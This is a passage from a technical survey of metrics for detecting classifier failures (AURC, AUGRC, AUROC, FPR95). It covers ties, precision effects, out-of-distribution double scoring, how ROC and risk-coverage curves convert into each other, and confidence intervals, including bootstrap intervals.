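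In the full benchmark, which averages five training runs on CIFAR-10, DG-Res ranks eighth of 13 methods by AURC and third by AUGRC, while MCD-PE ranks fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC. Jaeger and colleagues' earlier table for the same benchmark reverses their AURC order, with 5.39 thousandths for DG-Res and 5.43 for MCD-PE. Neither AURC order means much, because a single failure with the highest confidence in just one of the five runs would shift the average by about 0.2 thousandths.

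Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the six datasets, and the rankings were stable when Traub and colleagues resampled the test images. This effect is substantial for research that compares methods by rank, but it is easy to overstate. In their table for the original test sets, the method in first place, or the group of methods tied for it, is the same by both measures on all six datasets. Many of the changes below first place are between methods with nearly equal scores. On the house-number images, for instance, averaging MSP over dropout runs moves from fourth to second, with an AUGRC of 3.40 against 3.41 for the two methods it overtakes.

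### When confident failures deserve extra weight

It is reasonable for any measure to give some extra weight to confident failures, because a failure with a very high score gets past every threshold an operator might choose, while one with a low score gets past only the most lenient. AUGRC already does this, with weights that fall linearly from the top rank to the bottom. The dispute is over whether the weight should rise much faster than linearly near the top.

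In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) train language models to give an answer with a stated confidence, using AURC's weights as the reward. The weight for an answer's rank is added if the answer is correct and subtracted if it is wrong. They argue that AURC's emphasis on confident answers is sensible because those answers tend to stay in the accepted set as the threshold rises. This is a fair reason for weights that increase with confidence, but it also applies to AUGRC's weights, so it is not a reason to prefer AURC's steeper ones.

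A better argument for AURC is based on the harm a mistake does. Suppose a laboratory can follow up 100 identified molecules a month and takes the 100 most confident, however many spectra it has measured. Every wrong identification among them wastes one of the 100 places, so the laboratory needs a low error rate among accepted predictions, and a failure near the top of the ranking is very harmful. Selective risk measures this error rate, and averaging it over coverages makes sense if the laboratory's coverage varies a lot from month to month. A hospital that must deal with every scan wants few undetected mistakes among all its patients, and each one does as much damage when the system accepts 90% of scans as when it accepts 10%, which is a reason to average generalized risk instead.

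Few systems reject nearly everything, however, and Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, propose leaving out low coverages. They start the excess area at the coverage equal to the classifier's accuracy, where a perfect detector would have accepted every correct prediction and no failures. All failures ranked above that point then have the same weight, even one ranked first.

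Restricting the area greatly changes their comparison of ImageNet classifiers. ViT, a transformer-based classifier, had an excess AURC of 25.3 thousandths, far better than Swin's 41.0 and ConvNeXt's 42.1. In the restricted area the three are practically equal, at 6.45, 6.53 and 6.38. Almost all of ViT's advantage therefore lay at coverages below about 84%, and it is a real advantage only if someone would run the classifier at those coverages. The restricted area also has a weakness, because its starting coverage depends on the classifier's accuracy. It starts at 84% for Swin but 72% for DenseNet121, an older network in the same table, so the two areas cover different ranges.

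AURC remains in use despite these objections. Separate papers led by Luo, Gogulapati and Jürgens all used it or a variant in 2026. Li and colleagues mention AUGRC as a recent alternative but based their new measure on AURC. For general comparisons of detectors, AUGRC nevertheless seems safer, since a few bad labels cannot decide the result. AURC is still worth reporting when earlier papers used it or when the application resembles the laboratory's. Anyone reporting it for these reasons should also look at the ten or so most confident failures, which takes a few minutes and shows whether the AURC reflects the detector or the labels.

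### Ties, endpoints and grids

Two programs can compute different AURCs from the same scores, usually because they handle tied scores or very low coverage differently, or average over different sets of coverages.

Ties matter most at the top of the ranking. Suppose that rounding gives the three most confident of the ten predictions the same score of 1, and that two of them are correct and one is a failure. A program that accepts predictions one at a time usually takes tied ones in the order they appear in the file. The AURC is then 25.1% if the failure comes third and 40.1% if it comes first. Jaeger and colleagues found this fault in the code published by Geifman and colleagues, and note that it adds considerable noise when many scores are exactly 0 or 1.

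Ties can be handled soundly in two ways. Jaeger and colleagues' program places a point on the curve only where the score changes, because no threshold can separate tied predictions. Gogulapati keeps one step per prediction but uses the expected risk if the tied predictions were in random order. In the example, this gives a risk of one third at each of the first three steps and an AURC of 31.8%. Luo and colleagues use a formula that assumes there are no ties, which is a strong assumption for language models that state their confidence in round numbers.

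Ties are also common in image classification, where they can come from the computer's number format. When one logit is much larger than the others, the softmax value is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the order among the most confident predictions disappears. Jaeger and colleagues measured what this does to MSP, using the same classifiers with different numerical precision:

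| Classifier and test images | Accuracy | AURC, 16-bit | AURC, 32-bit | AURC, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 94.35% | 8.35 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 98.76% | 7.61 | 3.48 | 0.95 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 91.62% | 36.3 | 15.0 | 14.2 |

For ViT on CIFAR-10, computing the softmax in 64-bit instead of the standard 32-bit precision cuts the AURC by almost three quarters and raises the AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%, with no change to the classifier or the detector. A new method that beats MSP on such a network may do so only because it avoids the rounding error. The remedy is to compute the softmax in 64-bit precision, or to divide the logits by a constant first so that fewer values round to 1.

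The endpoint problem follows from the same ties. If the three top predictions share a score, the lowest coverage that any threshold can reach is 30%, and the curve below that depends on a convention. Jaeger and colleagues extend the last risk, one third, back to zero coverage. With straight lines between the other points, the AURC is then 31.4%. They report that the code published with ConfidNet had no proper endpoint and let the risk drop to zero. That would remove 10 points from the area and give 21.4%, which is better than the 23.1% the detector would get by the same straight-line method if it had ranked the three predictions correctly. If the risk drops to zero in this way, a detector that gives every prediction the same score would have an AURC of zero.

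The fault remains in any program that records zero risk when the system accepts no predictions. Gogulapati avoids it by leaving the selective risk undefined in that case. Li and colleagues' published procedure sets the risk to zero, which can lower the left end of the curve.

Joining the points of the curve with straight lines instead of steps makes little difference on large test sets. For the ten predictions, it lowers the AURC from 25.1% to 23.1% and the AUGRC from 17% to 15%. With 9,000 predictions, it can change the AURC by at most about 0.05 thousandths, though a change that size would exceed the gap between DG-Res and MCD-PE in Jaeger and colleagues' table.

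Computing the risk on a coarse grid of coverages has a larger effect. Some programs save time by using, say, 100 evenly spaced coverages instead of computing the risk after every prediction. With 10,000 predictions, the first grid point covers 100 of them, so a failure ranked first never produces a risk of 100% on its own. Its contribution to AURC falls from 0.98 thousandths to 0.52 with 100 grid points and to 0.29 with ten. A coarse grid therefore makes AURC behave a little more like AUGRC, which may be a good thing, but the result can't be compared with one from a full curve. Papers should state the grid, the treatment of ties and the endpoint, or name the program and version that computed the area.

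### Separate thresholds for failures and OOD inputs

There is more than one way to include OOD inputs in a risk-coverage curve. Jaeger and colleagues count every OOD input as a failure but remove ordinary mistakes from tests on new classes, so that the result reflects the new classes alone. Li and colleagues keep both, and extend AURC to their system with two thresholds, one for being in-distribution and one for being correct. The result is DS-AURC, where DS stands for double scoring, with adjusted definitions:

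Coverage = accepted in-distribution inputs / all in-distribution inputs

Selective risk = (accepted misclassifications + accepted OOD inputs) / all accepted inputs

When a detector uses two thresholds, many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage but different risks. A strict OOD threshold with a lenient failure threshold might accept 80% of in-distribution inputs, and so might the reverse. DS-AURC divides the coverage axis into bins, takes the lowest risk any pair achieves in each bin, and computes the area under the resulting curve.

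Li and colleagues tested this with a network trained on CIFAR-100. The near OOD images came from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones included digits, textures and scenes. MSP served as the failure score throughout. Besides MSP itself, the OOD scores below include ReAct, which limits unusually large signals inside the network, and Gram, which looks at correlations between its internal features:

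| OOD score | AURC of that score alone, near / far | DS-AURC together with MSP, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.6 / 368.1 | 202.4 / 367.6 |
| ReAct | 213.5 / 336.0 | 199.6 / 331.4 |
| Gram | 536.1 / 548.6 | 201.1 / 313.1 |

All values are in thousandths. Gram is the worst of the three on its own because it separates correct predictions from ordinary mistakes poorly. As a partner for MSP, though, it gives the lowest DS-AURC on far OOD images of all the scores in the paper, so researchers who evaluated each score only on its own would have discarded it. Adding a second score helps very little on near OOD images.

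The improvements should be discounted somewhat. DS-AURC can never be worse than the AURC of either score used alone on the same grid, because the search over threshold pairs includes those that switch one threshold off. The search also uses the test labels to pick the best pair in each bin, which no operator can do. The first row gives an idea of the bias, since using MSP twice adds no information but still lowers the area by 0.2.

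In a separate experiment closer to real use, Li and colleagues chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then applied them to a test with handwritten digits. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of in-distribution inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. The pair of thresholds still did better than either alone on this unfamiliar data, scoring 26.0% against 24.4% for MSP and 24.9% for ReAct, a gain of about one point over the better single score. Choosing the thresholds on the test data would have raised the pair's score by almost six points, to 31.9%.

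## How the two kinds of curve translate into each other

An ROC curve and a risk-coverage curve plot results at the same thresholds. Each threshold determines how many correct predictions and how many failures the system accepts, and the two curves show these counts divided by different totals. Anyone who knows the classifier's accuracy can therefore convert one curve into the other.

### From an ROC point to risk and coverage

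Let *p* be the classifier's accuracy, so that failures make up a share 1 − *p* of all predictions. The system accepts a share TPR of the correct predictions and a share FPR of the failures, which gives:

Coverage = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Generalized risk = (1 − *p*) × FPR

Selective risk = generalized risk / coverage

For the running example, these formulas give the same values as the counts did, with a coverage of 0.893 + 0.027 = 92.0%. The same ROC point means something very different for a more or a less accurate classifier:

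| Accuracy | FPR95 | Coverage | Generalized risk | Selective risk | Failures among rejected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 45% | 94.5% | 0.45% | 0.48% | 10% |
| 94% | 45% | 92.0% | 2.7% | 2.93% | 41% |
| 80% | 45% | 85.0% | 9.0% | 10.6% | 73% |

About one accepted prediction in 34 is wrong with the 94% classifier, compared with more than one in ten with the 80% classifier. The FPR95 does not reflect this difference. To match the 94% classifier's selective risk of 2.93% at the same TPR, the 80% classifier would need a detector with an FPR95 of 11.5%.

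The conversion also works in reverse:

TPR = coverage × (1 − selective risk) / *p*

FPR = coverage × selective risk / (1 − *p*)

If a paper reports a selective risk of 2.5% at 90% coverage for the classifier with 94% accuracy, the TPR is 93.4% and the FPR is 37.5%. This conversion requires the accuracy, which a reader can get from the error rate at full coverage on the risk-coverage curve. A reader can therefore compute the whole ROC curve from the risk-coverage curve alone, but needs the accuracy as well to convert in the other direction. Gogulapati reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, which a reader who also knows the error rate at full coverage can convert into four points of the ROC curve.

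FPR95 compares detectors at equal TPR, which means at slightly different coverages. If a second detector on the 94% classifier has an FPR95 of 30%, it accepts 180 failures instead of 270, and its coverage is 91.1% instead of 92.0%. If an operator lowered the second detector's threshold to accept 90 more predictions, its coverage would match the first's, and it would accept at most 270 failures even if all 90 were wrong. The detector with the lower FPR95 therefore never has a higher risk at the other detector's coverage, though it may at other coverages.

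Accuracy also limits what any detector can achieve. The system cannot accept more correct predictions than the classifier makes, so the share of accepted predictions that are correct is at most *p* / coverage. For the 80% classifier at 92% coverage, even a perfect detector would leave a selective risk of 13%. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) recommend checking this limit before comparing any confidence scores. They asked eight small language models to name a patient's disease from a list of clinical findings. On ultra-rare diseases, the best model put the right diagnosis first in 4.6% of cases. A system that accepted the most confident tenth of that model's answers could be right on at most 46% of them, short of a target of 50%. One model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on these diseases, but a high AUROC does not raise the limit set by accuracy.

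### What AUGRC adds to AUROC

As mentioned earlier, AUGRC is the chance that the first of two random predictions is a failure and scores at least as high as the second. The second prediction is either correct or also a failure, and the two cases give the two terms of a formula that Traub and colleagues derived:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *p* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² / 2

The first term covers pairs of a failure and a correct prediction, which are drawn in that order with probability (1 − *p*) × *p*. The failure scores higher in a fraction 1 − AUROC of these pairs. The term therefore measures the detector's ranking mistakes and is zero when the ranking is perfect.

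The second term covers pairs of failures. The chance of drawing two failures is (1 − *p*)², and the first one drawn has the higher score half the time, which gives ½(1 − *p*)². This term depends only on accuracy, so no detector can reduce it, and it equals the AUGRC of a perfect ranking.

(Traub and colleagues put the formula into words as the chance that two random predictions are both failures, or that one is a failure and outscores a correct one. That chance is twice the AUGRC, since either of the two predictions can be the failure.)

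The formula's two terms are also areas on a plot of generalized risk against coverage. Converting the ROC plot to this one turns its square into a parallelogram with an area of *p* × (1 − *p*). The first term is the area of the part of the parallelogram below the curve, and the second is the area of a triangle beneath the parallelogram, (1 − *p*)² / 2. Selective risk involves a division, which distorts the square, so AURC has no comparable formula. It depends on the accuracy and the entire ROC curve.

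If the detector in the running example has an AUROC of 90%, its AUGRC is 5.64 + 1.80 = 7.44 thousandths. Raising the AUROC by one point would lower this by 0.56 thousandths, and raising the accuracy by one point would lower it by 1.44. One point of accuracy therefore has about the same effect here as two and a half points of AUROC. This ratio is different for other classifiers, and it may not suit a particular application.

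On a finite test set, the formula is exact if ties count half in the AUROC and straight lines join the points of the generalized risk curve. For the ten predictions used earlier, with an accuracy of 60% and an AUROC of 17/24, it gives 15%, whereas the sum over steps gave 17%. According to *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), the two versions always differ by the error rate divided by twice the number of predictions, which here is 0.4 / 20, or 2 percentage points. This difference can affect a close comparison between two classifiers, but it is the same for every detector on one classifier.

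For detectors on one fixed classifier, *p* is constant, so the AUGRC falls in a straight line as the AUROC rises. The two measures must then rank the detectors identically. Published results fit the formula closely. Jaeger and colleagues report the AUROC of three scores based on the same dropout runs on CIFAR-100, where the accuracy was 75.5%, and Traub and colleagues report the AUGRC of the same three scores:

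| Score based on the dropout runs | AUROC | AUGRC from the formula | AUGRC as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP of the averaged softmax values | 87.5% | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| Entropy of the averaged softmax values | 85.6% | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Disagreement between the runs (mutual information) | 84.1% | 59.4 | 59.4 |

If a paper compares detectors on one classifier and the same detector wins by both AUROC and AUGRC, the second metric therefore adds no evidence that this detector is better.

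Average AUROC and average AUGRC over several datasets can rank two detectors differently, even when the two measures agree on every dataset. The weight *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.16 for a classifier with 80% accuracy and 0.056 for one with 94%, so a difference in AUROC counts almost three times as much in the average AUGRC on the harder dataset. Accuracy hardly changes between training runs on the same data, so averaging over runs could affect only near-ties.

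The formula also assumes that all failures are equally bad, but Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to work with other measures of error. If mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one counted five times as much as the reverse, the weighting would affect the AUGRC but not the ordinary AUROC. The two could then rank detectors differently even on the same classifier.

### Where AURC and FPR95 can still disagree

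AURC and FPR95 can each rank detectors on one classifier differently from AUROC, and they can contradict each other. Adding FPR95 to the earlier comparison of detectors A and B, which each rank 20 predictions, shows this:

| Detector | Ranks of the failures | AUROC | AUGRC | AURC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 75% | 6.5% | 19.5% | 25% |
| B | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 75% | 6.5% | 7.7% | 100% |

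B has a much better AURC than A but a much worse FPR95. There are only 16 correct predictions, so reaching a 95% true positive rate requires accepting all of them, and by then A has accepted one of the four failures and B has accepted all four.

AURC depends mostly on the predictions with the highest scores, and FPR95 depends mostly on the correct predictions with the lowest scores. A detector that separates correct predictions from errors well at only one end of the score range therefore does well on only one measure.

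### Detectors that change the classifier

All of this assumes that the detectors judge the same predictions. A detector that alters the classifier's training or averages several of its outputs has its own set of failures, and extra failures that are easy to detect can make the worse system look better.

The running example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a new training method makes the classifier fail on 300 images that it used to get right. These 300 come from all parts of the old ranking, and they now get the lowest scores of all. Every other score stays the same. The threshold for a 95% TPR then stays where it was, and the detector rejects all 300 new failures:

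| | Original training | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 91% |
| Failures accepted / all failures | 270 / 600 | 270 / 900 |
| FPR95 | 45% | 30% |
| AUROC | 90% | 93.3% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 8,930 | 8,645 |
| Coverage | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Selective risk | 2.93% | 3.03% |
| AUGRC (thousandths) | 7.44 | 9.51 |

FPR95 and AUROC both improve a great deal, yet the new system is worse for its user. It accepts the same 270 mistakes but 285 fewer correct predictions. AUGRC and AURC both rise because the old failures move up the ranking as correct predictions above them disappear.

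The formula for AUGRC can show how much of the difference between two published results comes from accuracy. In the earlier comparison on CIFAR-100 of ConfidNet with MSP averaged over dropout runs, ConfidNet's higher AUROC (88.9% against 87.5%) makes its first term 1.4 thousandths lower, but its lower accuracy (73.3% against 75.5%) makes its second term 5.6 thousandths higher. ConfidNet's published AUGRC is therefore clearly worse, at 57.5 thousandths against 53.1.

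Bernhardt and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same dependence on accuracy. They avoid risk-coverage curves because a method can get a lower curve just by using a more accurate classifier. Their example is an ensemble, which averages several networks and is usually more accurate than one. On their images of kidney cells, single networks were 66.3% accurate and ensembles of three were 68.2% accurate. If both had an AUROC of 80%, the formula would give AUGRCs of 101.5 and 93.9 thousandths. The ensemble would appear 7% better at failure detection even though it ranked its predictions no better. They therefore use AUROC and the FPR at 80% TPR. They also use the same architecture for all methods and train nearly all the networks in the same way, with dropout even where a method does not need it.

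These choices suit different questions. Bernhardt and colleagues ask how well a score detects mistakes, while Jaeger and colleagues ask which complete system lets the fewest mistakes through. If an ensemble prevents mistakes, that should count only toward the second question.

But AUROC still depends on the classifier, as the example with 300 easy failures shows. Only using the same classifier for every method removes that influence, and Bernhardt and colleagues could not always do so. One method they tested, DUQ, bases its predictions and scores on an input's distance from the centre of each class and has to be trained separately. On the breast ultrasound images, DUQ classified 56.1% correctly, compared with 74.0% for the baseline. DUQ therefore failed on at least 17.9% of the test images that the baseline classified correctly, and an AUROC based on those failures is weak evidence of how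 well DUQ would detect the baseline's mistakes.

When a detector comes with its own training method, it is useful to compare its score with a plain softmax score on a classifier trained the same way. Traub and colleagues' results nearly allow this comparison for Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-100. Its own abstention score had an AUGRC of 64.3 thousandths, worse than the 55.2 thousandths for softmax entropy on networks trained with the same method but a slightly different setting. A comparison with ordinary networks alone would not have shown that the abstention score was the weaker part of the method.

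### How often the measures pick the same winners

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measures how well AUGRC and FPR95 agree in OOD detection. It compares 20 confidence scores in 48 settings, which combine four kinds of trained network, four training datasets and three degrees of difference between the training data and the OOD images. In each setting, it uses statistical tests to find a top group of scores that cannot be told apart from the best one.

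The winner by AUGRC was also in the top group by FPR95 in 40 of the 48 settings (83%). If the groups were unrelated, this would happen only about a fifth of the time, since the FPR95 groups contained 4.1 of the 20 scores on average. The original groups, based on the risk-coverage areas, contained only 2.5. Switching to FPR95 therefore mostly left more scores tied for first place and seldom replaced the winner. Because a larger group is more likely to include the AUGRC winner, the 83% overstates how often the same score would rank first on both measures.

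The benchmark is limited as evidence about failure detection for three reasons. It tested OOD images against correctly classified ordinary images and left out misclassified ordinary images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned the methods' settings for AUGRC, and they warn that the best scores might change under another measure. When the scores in a setting came from the same networks, AUGRC must rank them in the same order as AUROC, so the 83% largely measures how well FPR95 agrees with AUROC.

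Rankings by AUROC and AURC agree less when the classifiers differ. Jaeger and colleagues ranked 12 methods by both. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet came first by AUROC and sixth by AURC, and on corrupted versions of the images it came first and eighth. On CIFAR-10, a method that trains the network to state its own confidence came first by AURC and sixth by AUROC. Some of these changes in rank come from the weight AURC gives to confident failures, but differences in accuracy clearly matter too. On the corrupted images, ConfidNet's classifier was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the networks averaged over dropout runs.

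The area under a curve and a single operating point can also rank uncertainty scores differently when the scores come from the same classifier. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) used ten uncertainty scores from one network to decide which eye scans a doctor should check for diabetic damage. It measured risk as the share of accepted scans with serious damage that the network graded as safe. The best four scores were in the same order by area under the risk curve and by risk at 80% coverage. Two lower-ranked scores had almost equal areas, 0.452 and 0.457, but the one with the larger area had the lower risk at 80% coverage, 34.1% against 36.7%. A clinic that planned to refer a fifth of its scans would learn more from the risks at 80% coverage.

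### Which measures to report together

The right combination depends on the question and on whether the detectors share a classifier:

| Question | Classifier | Measures to report |
|---|---|---|
| Which score ranks predictions better overall? | The same | AUROC, or AUGRC in its place |
| Which score catches more failures when few correct predictions may be lost? | The same | FPR95, with AUROC for context |
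| Which complete system lets fewer mistakes through? | Different | AUGRC, with accuracy and AUROC to explain the difference |
| What will the user of one system experience? | One | Coverage and selective risk at a threshold set in advance |
| Is the required performance possible at all? | Any | Accuracy, compared with the required share correct × coverage |

For most papers on failure detection, accuracy, AUROC and FPR95 are a good minimum to report. A reader can calculate the AUGRC from accuracy and AUROC, and coverage and both kinds of risk at 95% TPR from accuracy and FPR95. In Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, for example, MSP had an FPR95 of 67.86%, which looks poor but is hard to interpret on its own. Combined with the classifier's accuracy of about 66%, it means that the system accepts 86% of all predictions and that 27% of the accepted predictions are wrong.

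AURC cannot be calculated from these three numbers, so a paper that uses it to compare results with earlier work has to report it separately. When the detectors use different classifiers, AUGRC should also have its own column, because few readers will calculate it themselves and the ranking by AUROC may be the opposite of the one that matters to a user.

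## How far a finite test set can mislead

The FPR95 of 45% in the running example comes from one set of 10,000 test images. Another 10,000 images from the same source would give a slightly different value, even with the same trained classifier and detector. The standard error is the typical difference between the result on one test set and the result on an unlimited test set. The difference is less than two standard errors about 95% of the time, so the measured value plus or minus two standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

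According to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration requires such intervals from companies that submit AI-enabled medical devices for approval, but research papers often leave them out.

### Two sources of error in FPR95

An evaluator computes FPR95 from a sample of failures, at a threshold estimated from a sample of correct predictions. Both samples add error. For large test sets:

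Variance of FPR95 = FPR × (1 − FPR) / *n*(failures) + *s*² × 0.95 × 0.05 / *n*(correct)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Koopmeiners and Feng (2011) give the formula for medical tests in *Asymptotic properties of the sequential empirical ROC, PPV and NPV curves* and credit the underlying theory to a 1996 paper by Hsieh and Turnbull. Koopmeiners and Feng hold the FPR fixed and estimate the TPR, but note that the results for the reverse case are nearly identical.

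The first term is the error from counting failures. If the threshold were known exactly, each failure would pass it independently with a probability of 45%. With 600 failures, the standard error of the share that passes would be √(0.45 × 0.55 / 600), or 2.0 percentage points.

The second term is the error from the threshold. The evaluator's threshold accepts exactly 95% of the 9,400 correct predictions in the test set, but on an unlimited test set it might accept 94.8% or 95.2%. The standard error of that share is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 9,400), or 0.22 points. The slope *s* is the number of points the FPR changes when the TPR changes by one point near the threshold. Multiplying the standard error by *s* gives the resulting error in the FPR.

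An evaluator can read *s* off the ROC curve. Suppose the detector's FPR is 40.2% at a TPR of 94% and 50.7% at a TPR of 96%. The FPR rises by 10.5 points while the TPR rises by two, so *s* is about 5.25. (These figures assume normally distributed scores that match both operating points given earlier, an FPR of 45% at a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% at a TPR of 70%.) The threshold therefore adds an error of 5.25 × 0.22, or about 1.2 points.

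Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.3 points, so the 95% interval for the FPR95 is about 40% to 50%.

The formula is approximate but works well at moderate sample sizes. Koopmeiners and Feng simulated 10,000 studies with only 50 patients in each group, and the variance of the estimates was within about 4% of the prediction. But they fixed the rate at 20% and 40%, and rates nearer 0 or 100% need more data. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) also estimates the slope from the measured curve, but its proof that the estimate becomes accurate as the sample grows does not cover the extreme ends of the curve. With 9,400 correct predictions, the approximation is probably safe at a TPR of 95%, but not at 99.9%.

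The false alarm rate at 95% detection has nearly the same standard error in this example, 2.3 points, but here the threshold is set from the 600 failures, and almost all of the error comes from the threshold term. Changing the positive class therefore does not compensate for having few failures.

Confidence bands on a ROC plot can make the error look smaller than it is. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) describes this optical illusion for a map of gold deposits, where the band looks extremely narrow because the curve is steep. Near a TPR of 95% the curve is nearly flat, so a band showing the error in the TPR can look narrow even when the error in the FPR is large. In the running example, that band would extend only 0.9 points above and below the curve, while the FPR is uncertain by 4.6 points to either side.

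### The number of failures as the sample size

An accurate classifier leaves few failures to test a detector on. The table keeps the FPR95 at 45% and the slope at 5.2, and changes only the accuracy:

| Accuracy | Failures in 10,000 images | Standard error of FPR95 | Images needed for a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 1.7 points | 28,000 |
| 94% | 600 | 2.3 points | 55,000 |
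| 99% | 100 | 5.1 points | 260,000 |
| 99.4% | 60 | 6.5 points | 425,000 |

Even in a test set of 10,000 images, having only 60 failures gives a 95% interval from about 32% to 58%, which would include both a fairly good detector and a poor one. The ViT classifier in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark is close to this situation, because its 98.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 means only about 124 failures per 10,000 images.

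With 600 failures, even an unlimited supply of correct predictions would reduce the standard error only from 2.3 to 2.0 points. Halving it requires about four times as many correctly and incorrectly classified images. Adding unusually hard images would produce failures faster, but the FPR95 would then describe a different set of inputs.

Small medical datasets can yield few failures even when the classifier is weak. On the breast ultrasound test set that Bernhardt and colleagues used, their baseline misclassified about 41 images. If a detector accepted half of those, the counting term alone would give a standard error of 8 percentage points. A paper that reports FPR95 should also state the number of failures so that readers can work out the counting term.

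### The standard error of the AUROC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of the AUROC. With *A* for the AUROC and correct predictions as the positives, it reads:

Variance of AUROC = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*(correct) − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*(failures) − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*(correct) × *n*(failures))

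*Q*₁ is the chance that two random correct predictions both score above one random failure. *Q*₂ is the chance that one random correct prediction scores above two random failures. They account for the dependence between the pairs that make up the AUROC, since a single confident failure puts thousands of pairs in the wrong order. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, and the AUROC was 89.3% with a standard error of 3.2 points.

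Shortcut formulas estimate both chances from the AUROC, *A*, alone. The usual one for *Q*₁ is *A*/(2 − *A*), and GraphPad, which makes the statistics program Prism, gives the one for *Q*₂ as 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). These formulas assume particular score distributions and can be far off when one class is much larger than the other. The normally distributed scores in the running example have an AUROC of 92%, slightly above the 90% assumed earlier, and a true standard error of 0.46 points. The shortcuts give 0.36 points if correct predictions are the positives and 0.77 if failures are, although the AUROC is the same either way.

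It is better to compute the error from the scores themselves, with the method of DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. For each failure, it finds the share of correct predictions that score higher, and for each correct prediction the share of failures that score lower. The variance of the AUROC is then approximately:

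(variance of the failures' shares) / *n*(failures) + (variance of the correct predictions' shares) / *n*(correct)

This form also shows why the area under a curve usually varies less than a single point on it. For FPR95, each failure counts as 0 or 1, and with 45% of failures accepted, these values have a standard deviation of 0.50. For AUROC, each failure counts as a share, which is close to 1 for most failures and has a standard deviation of only 0.10 here. A small change in a failure's rank changes its share slightly, but near the FPR95 threshold it can change the failure's value from 0 to 1. AUROC also doesn't require estimating a threshold.

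The fivefold difference in standard errors overstates the advantage of the AUROC, because differences between detectors are also smaller on that scale. If a better detector raises the scores of all correct predictions by the same small amount, just enough to lower the FPR95 by one point, the AUROC rises by only 0.23 points. Measured in standard errors, the change in AUROC is only about 15% larger than the change in FPR95. This advantage is still useful, since an evaluator using FPR95 would need about a third more test images to match it. But with 60 failures, the standard error of the AUROC is 1.4 points, so using the AUROC does not make up for having too few failures in the test set.

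### A few failures can decide the AURC

The AURC can vary much more between test sets than the total number of failures suggests, because a few very confident failures can account for much of it. Such failures are rare, so their number varies a lot by chance relative to its average. If test sets from the same source contain one on average, about 37% will have none and 26% will have two or more.

Deep Gamblers had four confident failures in the comparison by Traub and colleagues, but it might easily have had two or seven on another test set. The AURC of a detector without confident failures varies much less between test sets, but we cannot tell from a single test set whether their absence is typical or due to chance.

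### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap gives an interval for any of these measures without a formula. It treats the test set as a stand-in for the source it came from, and draws new test sets from it:

1. Save the confidence score and the failure label of every test prediction.
2. Draw 10,000 predictions at random from the 10,000, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
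3. Find the threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions in this resample, and compute the FPR95 at that threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. If the program keeps the original threshold in every resample, it leaves out the error in estimating the threshold, and the standard error in the running example is 2.0 points instead of 2.3. The paper introducing *pROC*, a widely used program for ROC analysis, points out that an interval at a fixed threshold and an interval at a fixed rate mean different things. Keeping the threshold is correct when the evaluator set it in advance on other data. The FPR is then an ordinary proportion, so standard formulas give its interval, and the TPR needs an interval as well.

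Step 2 can also be done separately for each class, so that every resample contains exactly 600 failures. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), on detecting AI-written text, resamples human and AI documents separately 2,000 times and notes that the intervals hold only for those fixed numbers of texts. This is reasonable where the researchers chose the numbers. In failure detection, the number of failures depends on the classifier, and in another test set of 10,000 it would typically differ from 600 by about 24.

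Resampling failures and correct predictions separately keeps the number of failures fixed. This hardly matters for FPR95 and AUROC, but it makes the intervals for the AUGRC and the AURC too narrow, because both depend directly on accuracy. In the running example, chance variation in the number of failures contributes slightly more to the standard error of the AUGRC than the error in the AUROC does.

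The number of resamples affects only how precisely the program locates the ends of the interval. According to the *pROC* paper, 2,000 resamples give a good estimate of the first significant digit and 10,000 a fair estimate of the second. Toure and Stephens used 200 for their eye scans, which leaves about five results beyond each end. In the running example, each end would move by about 0.4 points from one run to the next with 200 resamples, and by 0.06 points with 10,000. Since the computation usually takes seconds or minutes, there is little reason to stop at 200.

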